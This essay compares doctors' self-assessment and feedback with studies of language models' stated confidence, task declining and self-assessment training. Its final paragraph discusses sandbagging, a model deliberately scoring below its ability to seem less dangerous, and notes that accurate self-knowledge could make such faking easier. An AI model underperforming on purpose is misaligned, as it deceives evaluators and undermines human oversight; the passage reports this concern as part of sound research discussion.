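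This is a problem for ratings by colleagues, because the doctors who most overrate themselves get the worst surprises. Sargeant (2015), in *Reflecting upon multisource feedback as ‘assessment for learning’*, discusses two possible improvements to a Dutch scheme that collects ratings of residents from colleagues and patients. Residents could also rate themselves, to see where their views differ from those of others, and programme directors could pay more attention to how they discuss the report with residents. Both seem sensible, but discussing the report can't make careless ratings accurate.

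*A Qualitative Study of Senior Residents' Strategies to Prepare for Unsupervised Practice* suggests that doctors can use feedback they don't fully believe. The residents thought that exam results, procedure logs and supervisors' evaluations matched their own sense of their gaps poorly, but they still used them to correct their self-assessments. One said he had to trust his seniors to tell him if he wasn't ready. That trust is reasonable only if seniors speak up, and Sargeant and colleagues' interviews suggest that they sometimes don't.

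### What regulators and boards now collect

Regulators increasingly require doctors to look at outside evidence, even where doctors still choose what to study. In the United Kingdom, doctors discuss their whole practice at a yearly appraisal. They must also collect formal feedback from colleagues and patients at least once in each revalidation cycle, which usually lasts five years. Australia similarly requires doctors to review their performance and measure outcomes.

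Two of the programmes that Sargeant and colleagues studied in 2008 gave doctors such evidence. Family doctors in Alberta rated themselves, collected ratings from other people, and received a report comparing their scores with those of family doctors in general. American internists audited their medical records, surveyed patients where applicable, and examined how their practice was organised. This second programme asked for more than a rating, because the internists then had to change something in response to what they found and consider the effect.

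Many American specialty boards now test doctors' knowledge through longitudinal assessment, in which they answer small sets of questions regularly over several years instead of sitting one long exam. Some programmes also ask doctors how confident they are in each answer. Fraundorf and colleagues note that the boards use different scales, often with vague labels, and that too many steps on a scale can make the ratings less accurate.

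Even vague labels could be useful if the boards reported the results to doctors. A doctor who learned that a quarter of her "very confident" answers were wrong, something her patients would seldom tell her, could then check more often when she feels that sure.

Regular questions from a board may also counter two bad study habits by making doctors keep testing themselves, which they would probably not choose to do. Fraundorf and colleagues describe research showing that people stop studying once they can give the right answer, because they don't allow for forgetting, and that they prefer rereading to testing themselves, although testing helps them remember more.

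Letting doctors choose their own topics might make the questions more relevant, but it conflicts with the boards' other job of deciding who keeps a certificate. If one cardiologist answers questions mainly on heart failure and another mainly on valve disease, their scores are hard to compare, and neither score shows competence across cardiology, which a patient might assume the certificate guarantees.

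There is also some direct evidence against letting doctors choose what to study. Fraundorf and colleagues cite an experiment by Sibley and colleagues in which continuing education improved the quality of care only on topics the doctors had not wanted to study, perhaps because they were already good at the subjects they liked. This was a single experiment, but unlike most of this research, it measured care rather than test scores or self-ratings.

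The evidence for showing doctors data about their work is broader. Staal and colleagues cite a review by Jamtvedt and colleagues, which found that audit with feedback can improve professional practice and adherence to guidelines. Kuhn and colleagues describe report cards that compare a doctor's results with those of peers, on measures such as deaths after surgery, and say these have improved some outcomes. When they wrote, no such cards existed for diagnosis, where doctors generally know least about their own record.

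This evidence supports audit and feedback, which is one part of what regulators require. It doesn't show that appraisal meetings, ratings by colleagues or regular board questions improve care, or that audit works equally well when doctors do it to keep their licences. The best form of feedback is also uncertain. The emergency clinicians in the pneumonia study liked seeing how they compared with their peers, but Fraundorf and colleagues cite research outside medicine in which people responded more to their results than to their rank.

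### When "look it up" fails

Outside data on past patients can't show a doctor what to do for her current one. The usual safeguard there is to look something up or ask a colleague, and its first weakness is that a doctor does this only when she feels some doubt. Agrawal's students would have made more than half of their errors on questions they chose to answer.

The second weakness is that doubt doesn't always lead to action, because asking for help takes time and can hurt a person's reputation. The evidence on time is mixed, since one study that Fraundorf and colleagues cite found that the time needed made no difference. The harm to reputation may be greater for people from disadvantaged groups, who risk confirming a stereotype that they are less able or need more help.

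Most of this research did not involve doctors, and Fraundorf and colleagues would like to see studies of the resources doctors actually use, such as the online reference UpToDate. Doctors in the focus groups also feared looking ignorant. One said he did not want to speak up in case he turned out to be "deficient" in medical knowledge. Another admitted that doctors sometimes fudge an answer to a patient to sound coherent, and said they should notice when they do this and fill the gap in their knowledge. Meyer's internists looked more things up on hard cases but did not ask for more second opinions. A doctor may likewise find it easier to consult a website than a person, even though she won't learn from a website that she has asked the wrong question.

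Looking something up can also give people the illusion that they know it themselves. Fraundorf and colleagues cite six papers that found this effect and one that did not. They did not search the literature systematically, so the count is only a rough guide, but the effect seems real in at least some circumstances.

This hardly matters for the patient being treated, as long as the doctor found the right answer. The risk is to a later patient. Suppose the doctor looks up the dose of a drug she seldom prescribes, and six months later another patient needs it. If she now feels that she knows the dose, she may not check, even if she has forgotten part of it or the guidance has changed. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens in clinics. That possibility is at least a reason for hospitals to build the check into their prescribing software for dangerous drugs, so that it appears whether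 or not the doctor feels unsure.

The same illusion complicates the boards' confidence ratings. A doctor who rates herself with a reference open may be judging what she can look up as well as what she knows. Fraundorf and colleagues therefore recommend that self-assessments allow only the resources doctors will have at work.

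## Studies of self-reports by language models

A user can ask a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, how good it is at medicine or how sure it is of the answer it has just given. If models were like doctors, a model's confidence in a single answer would be more informative than its rating of its general ability. A user might learn more from what the model did, such as declining a task or checking a source, than from any rating it gave. Neither its ratings nor its behavior would replace a test on questions with known answers.

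The analogy between people and language models could easily fail, because people judge what they know from cues such as how quickly an answer comes, and a model's confidence may not depend on anything similar. A researcher can also collect a model's confidence on a thousand questions and add up the figures, whereas a person who has just finished a test can't recall exactly how sure she was of each answer. The researcher therefore has little need to ask the model for an overall estimate, although the sum will still be too high if the individual ratings are too high.

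### Estimated totals and single answers

In 2025 Trent Cash and colleagues published a study much like the one at McMaster, where students estimated their scores before and after a test. According to Bittel's account from Carnegie Mellon University, *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the researchers gave people and four chatbots the same tasks, including answering trivia questions, predicting the results of American football games and identifying hand-drawn sketches. Both groups were overconfident beforehand. Afterwards people lowered their estimates, while the chatbots tended to raise theirs. Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had got 14 right.

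The researchers collected their data over two years from models that have since been replaced, so the figures are now mostly of historical interest.

The same chatbots were better at judging single answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) report that the models in Cash's study separated their right answers from their wrong ones about as well as people did, or better. In *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, Steyvers and Peters (2025) caution that Cash and colleagues used a measure of this ability, called resolution, that tends to rise with accuracy on the task itself, and did not correct for this.

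This looks like the pattern in people, who estimate their total scores poorly but have useful doubts about individual answers. However, the comparison has the same flaw as the one in the trivia experiments, because the researchers judged the totals and the doubts by different standards. Ratings can be higher for every right answer than for any wrong one and still add up to an inflated total.

Most studies of models measure resolution with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means the ratings are useless for finding errors, and 1 means they separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. The imaginary doctor with the ten cases would score 0.80.

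Some recent models do better than that on trivia. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer (not the Meyer who studied internists), Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models 99 questions and had them state their confidence with each answer. AUROC was 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5. But the models made only nine and eight errors respectively, so one or two more confident mistakes would have lowered the scores noticeably.

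### When the obvious answer is wrong

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, found almost the opposite. Six models had to match three answers about happiness, each a few sentences long, to their writers, who were 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal, and the 45-year-old's was a casual one about hockey tickets, so style was a misleading clue to age.

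Three of the models did about as well as guessing, with average confidence between 73% and 88%. Within each model, the correlation between confidence and being right was weak. It was 0.12 for Claude Fable 5, close to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4, and between −0.14 and −0.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o. Each model's ratings varied fairly little, but the averages differed a lot between models. Lee concluded that stated confidence predicted which model had answered much better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

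Averaging the ratings would not have helped a user choose among the models either. When the models saw the texts without any background, Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with average confidence of 67%, and DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time with average confidence of 88%. Across all six models, the correlation between average confidence and accuracy was about −0.5, though six models are too few to establish a negative relationship. The ultrasound students' average confidence, by contrast, ranked them fairly well. A model's average confidence may reflect its reporting habits more than its ability.

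Lee's study used only three texts, and they were unusual in that the obvious reading was wrong. Koriat found that people's confidence also misleads on questions that most of them get wrong. Lee's study is therefore good evidence that a model's item-level confidence can fail completely, but it doesn't show how often this happens, which is why Lee presents it as a case study. Meyer and colleagues' trivia questions are close to the other extreme, since their models answered more than 90% of them correctly.

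### Predicting success on programming tasks

Programming is a useful test because software can check the result. Barkan and colleagues gave Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 short Python tasks, and each model estimated its probability of success before attempting each task. This estimate concerns a particular task but comes before any work on it, so it is more like a surgeon's decision to accept an operation than her self-monitoring during it.

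Every model overestimated its success rate, even though the instructions warned that failure would be "a very costly mistake". Most could partly distinguish the tasks they would pass from those they would fail, with an AUROC above 0.5. More capable models were not generally better at this, but Claude models were an exception. As their general ability rose, their overconfidence fell steadily and they seemed to get better at distinguishing the two kinds of task.

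For these short tasks, the researchers had to turn off the step-by-step reasoning that many models now do before they reply. Otherwise a model could have solved the whole task in its reasoning before predicting whether it would succeed. The figures therefore don't show how well a model predicts its success when it can reason first.

A further experiment did allow reasoning. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic worked as agents, meaning they used software tools to carry out a job in many steps. They tried to fix 499 real bugs in existing programs, with up to 70 actions for each. After every action, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its work.

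Most models' estimates did not improve as they worked, although the researchers had expected them to and the theory of cues would also suggest it. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The final estimate separated successes from failures significantly better than the first in only four of the ten models. Reasoning models were no better than non-reasoning models.

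The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on faults they would go on to fix, so their resolution improved at first. But their confidence also rose slowly on faults they would fail to fix, and the two groups eventually became harder to distinguish. Oskamp's clinicians made a similar mistake as they learned more about a patient. Several Sonnet models distinguished the two groups much better when they reviewed the finished work. It therefore seems worth asking an agent to judge its finished work afresh instead of relying on its last progress report, though neither assessment shows that the program works.

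The newest models in this experiment were GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, and later models may behave differently. Lee cites a 2026 study by Kaddour and colleagues that also found overconfidence in agents working over many steps.

### Asking about effort

Confidence may not be the best thing to ask about. In the 2021 experiment on internal medicine residents, the residents felt that the cases they had misdiagnosed had taken more effort. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, asked 12 models a similar question on 38 kinds of task, from coding to moral judgement. After each answer, the model rated its confidence, the effort required, its ability and its understanding from 1 to 10. It also rated three emotional qualities, such as how pleasant the task was.

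Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted errors at least as well as confidence did. The best rating for each model had a higher AUROC than confidence, by an average of 0.07 to 0.10 depending on the type of model and the difficulty of the tasks. Effort was the most useful rating for tasks that needed reasoning. Ability and confidence did better for recalling facts, which makes sense because a person can also fail to recall a name without trying very hard. The emotional ratings predicted little.

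Picking the best of seven ratings afterwards somewhat overstates the gain, since a user would have to choose one in advance. More careful ways of asking for confidence also closed much of the gap in some models. When GPT-5.2 mini rated its confidence in each step of its solution, AUROC reached 0.88, compared with 0.89 for a simple rating of ability. In the two open models tested this way, effort ratings still did much better than confidence ratings.

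Nobody knows what a model's effort rating measures. The rating still predicted errors after the researchers allowed for the length of the question and the answer, so it doesn't reflect length alone. Larger models also reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks, which suggests that the rating depends on the model as well as the task.

Each model gave the rating of ability after answering a particular question, and the rating could change with the next question, so despite its name it is not a global self-assessment. Its success is more evidence for asking models about single answers, and doesn't show that a model can usefully describe how good it is at mathematics.

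### What models do when they can decline

Skipping a question was one of the better signs of doubt in Eva and Regehr's trivia experiments. Barkan and colleagues gave language models a similar choice. Each model received nine offers of programming work in a row and could see the results of its earlier attempts. If it accepted an offer, it earned a dollar for success and lost a dollar for failure. Half the tasks were within its ability, so accepting every offer would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the tasks it could do would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

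Some models learned to decline tasks. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of them, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and made roughly zero profit. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 gained the most.

The successful models made more money mainly because they accepted fewer tasks, and their resolution improved only slightly. Suppose a model can do 50 tasks out of 100. If it accepts them all, it earns 50 dollars and loses 50. If it accepts only the 50 it is most confident about and succeeds on 32, it earns 32 dollars and loses 18, for a profit of 14. Its confidence ratings are no better than before, but it has a more suitable cut-off for accepting tasks, which the doctor with the ten cases also needed.

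Sonnet 3.5 accepted about the right number of tasks even though its stated chance of success still averaged more than 50%, so its decisions were in one respect more accurate than its estimates. But the models' decisions closely followed their stated probabilities, so a refusal added little information about a particular task beyond the rating. Accepting half the tasks may also have been partly luck, because the models were generally cautious about risk, and the same caution would have cost them money if most of the tasks had been easy.

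Two features of the design also helped the models. The researchers told them to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence and be more careful, a much clearer lesson than most doctors get. The researchers also used tasks that all the tested models had solved or all had failed (with small adjustments for two late additions). A model could therefore do well by recognising tasks that were hard for all of them, without any information specific to itself.

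Bhattacharyya and colleagues let models decline ordinary questions, with no payments involved. They tested six models on a set of hard tasks under several conditions. The table shows the percentage the models got right among the questions they chose to answer.

| Model | Had to answer | Could decline | Considered confidence first | Considered effort first | Considered confidence, effort and ability first |
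|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 mini | 38.5 | 44.8 | 45.6 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 28.2 | 32.2 | 35.2 | 39.4 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2 | 44.4 | 45.7 | 46.9 | 53.4 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 52.4 | 52.5 | 52.8 | 53.0 | 53.2 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 27.7 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 29.4 | 29.3 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 26.6 | 27.4 | 27.8 | 27.0 | 29.3 |

Claude and DeepSeek did considerably better when they were asked about more than their confidence before deciding whether to answer. The extra questions made little difference for the other four models. Even at best, the models were wrong on nearly half or more of the questions they chose to answer.

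Gemini's ratings before each task helped predict which questions it would get wrong, yet it declined so few questions that its accuracy hardly changed. A user would have learned more from its ratings than from its behaviour, the reverse of what the medical findings suggest. Gemini resembles the doctors who felt less sure of a case but didn't ask for help, though a model has no reputation to protect. One possible reason it declined so few questions is that developers train models partly on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer answers that sound confident, as Steyvers and Peters point out.

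*Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), describes the same gap more generally. Models can often predict their performance to some extent, but this seldom leads them to change their approach reliably.

A researcher can also look for doubt without asking a model about it, by repeating a question and checking whether the answers agree. This worked less well than stated confidence in Meyer and colleagues' trivia study, where agreement among three extra answers had an AUROC of 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Claude. More answers might have done better, since three allow only four possible scores, but they would not have fixed the main problem, which is that a model can make the same mistake every time. All three extra answers repeated the original error in four of DeepSeek's nine mistakes and two of Claude's eight.

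Another hidden signal is the probability that a model assigns to each possible answer as it writes. According to Steyvers and Peters, these probabilities have tended to track accuracy more closely than the confidence the model states. Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite studies that found the opposite in models trained on people's preferences, as most models in use now are. Behaviour and hidden signals are therefore not reliably more informative than asking the model directly.

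### Training models to judge themselves

The Dutch trials left it unclear whether feedback makes doctors better judges of their own answers. Steyvers and Peters report that training can improve people's calibration, but that there is no evidence it improves their resolution. Training can improve both in language models.

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained small open models to decide, before answering, whether to attempt a question or pass it to a stronger model. To find out which questions a model could handle, they had it try each one five times. They then compared supervised training, in which the model learned to imitate examples of the right decision, with reinforcement learning, in which it made its own decisions and received a reward for correct ones.

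Reinforcement learning generally worked better. The researchers scored decisions to attempt or pass on a problem from 0 to 1, giving both equal weight, so a model that attempts everything does badly. For one model with four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), this score rose from 0.51 to 0.80 in mathematics without any loss in its ability to solve the problems. The simplest supervised training damaged the ability that models were learning to judge, leaving them on average with about a third of their original performance in mathematics and a fifth in science.

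One of the supervised models also shows that an overall estimate can be accurate even when many decisions on individual questions are wrong. It chose to attempt 82.4% of the mathematics questions and could solve 81.8% of them, but it decided correctly whether to attempt a question only 79.0% of the time. Random choices at the same rates would have been right about 71% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.29, the same as for the faculty internists in Friedman's study. The model trained by reinforcement learning decided correctly 87.8% of the time.

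The skill transferred to new subjects, but unevenly. Two models trained on science scored 0.79 and 0.78 on mathematics. When trained on mathematics and tested on science, they scored 0.63 and 0.51. Their best programming scores rose from 0.36 to 0.64 for the smaller model and from 0.41 to 0.63 for the larger one, although neither kind of training included programming. Before training, both models attempted every programming problem. Afterwards they still attempted 83% to 92%, although a single attempt succeeded only 57% to 68% of the time. Some of this gap may come from the mathematics training, which counted a problem as solvable if any of five attempts was right.

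Yang and colleagues also checked whether the models had merely learned to recognise hard problems, which most of the exam studies did not do. They measured how often an unrelated model, OLMoE, solved each programming problem. After controlling for OLMoE's success rates, the trained models' decisions still correlated with their own success rates, at 0.22 to 0.32. After controlling for the models' own success rates, their decisions correlated with OLMoE's at only 0.04 to 0.09. An average over many models would measure difficulty better than OLMoE alone, but this is fairly direct evidence that the decisions reflected something about the particular model.

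#### What the training teaches

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, studied what models learn when they are trained to predict their own accuracy. They tested ten open models on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. The models answered without reasoning first, so their success depended mainly on what they already knew. Before training, stated confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of the training. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers measured confidence after training from the models' internal activity instead of asking for it in words.

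On many questions, the models had learned to predict their consistency, meaning how strongly they favoured one option over the others, rather than their accuracy. The two usually go together, because a model that has learned the right answer will favour it strongly, but they differ when a model strongly favours a wrong answer. One model trained on medical questions was tested on specialties it had not trained on, such as ophthalmology. Its confidence correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy, and it was far too confident on many questions that it nearly always got wrong.

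In arithmetic, however, the test questions closely resembled the training questions, and the same model's confidence correlated at 0.99 with its accuracy. Yax and colleagues concluded that models learn their actual success rates only on material close to what they trained on, and rely on consistency elsewhere. Consistency appeared earlier in training and carried over to other subjects.

This makes models look more like people, since Koriat's theory also holds that a person's confidence depends partly on how consistently their thoughts favour one answer. A model with a firm false belief about a drug would probably report high confidence in it even after this kind of training. The study tested only fairly small models that answered without reasoning, so it can't show whether larger ones have the same weakness.

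Steyvers and Peters describe experiments in which training made a model's stated confidence in individual answers more accurate, and some of the gain carried over to other subjects. The training did not help the model choose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. A person who became better at rating each question would presumably find that choice easier too. With a model, a user can get around the problem by asking for its confidence on each question separately and comparing the numbers.

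### Checks from outside the model

The wording of a request for a model's confidence affects the rating it gives. Meyer and colleagues asked their two models to rate their confidence in the same answers again, using different wording. One version asked for the chance that the answer was wrong instead of right. The ratings moved by an average of 4 to 8 percentage points, and 4% to 9% of answers crossed the 80% mark. A user who relied on self-reports alone and checked every answer below 80% would therefore check a somewhat different set depending on the wording.

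A model's convincing account of a past mistake is also a poor guide to its accuracy. In most of her sessions, Lee told the models who had written each text and asked them to explain their choices. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotypes in 68 of 114 explanations, far more often than any other model, and in the passages Lee read it was describing its own reasoning. It was also the least accurate and most confident model when it saw the texts without background. Each session started afresh, so it could not learn from its explanations, but a user who read them might have thought it unusually aware of its limits.

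Outside tests need checking as well. Automatic marking against an answer key put the accuracy of Meyer and colleagues' models at 86% and 88%. When the researchers inspected every answer marked wrong, they found several that were right, and accuracy rose to 91% and 92%. Such mistakes matter a great deal in research on confidence, because a right answer marked wrong looks like overconfidence. The researchers did not inspect the answers marked right, some of which may have been wrong.

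Doctors taking exams usually want to do well, but some researchers worry that a language model might deliberately score below its real ability, for instance to seem less dangerous than it is. Barkan and colleagues point out that to reach a chosen score, the model would need to know which questions it could answer. An overconfident model would get more wrong than it intended, and testers might notice the suspiciously low score. Training that makes a model's self-reports more accurate may therefore also make its test results easier to fake.
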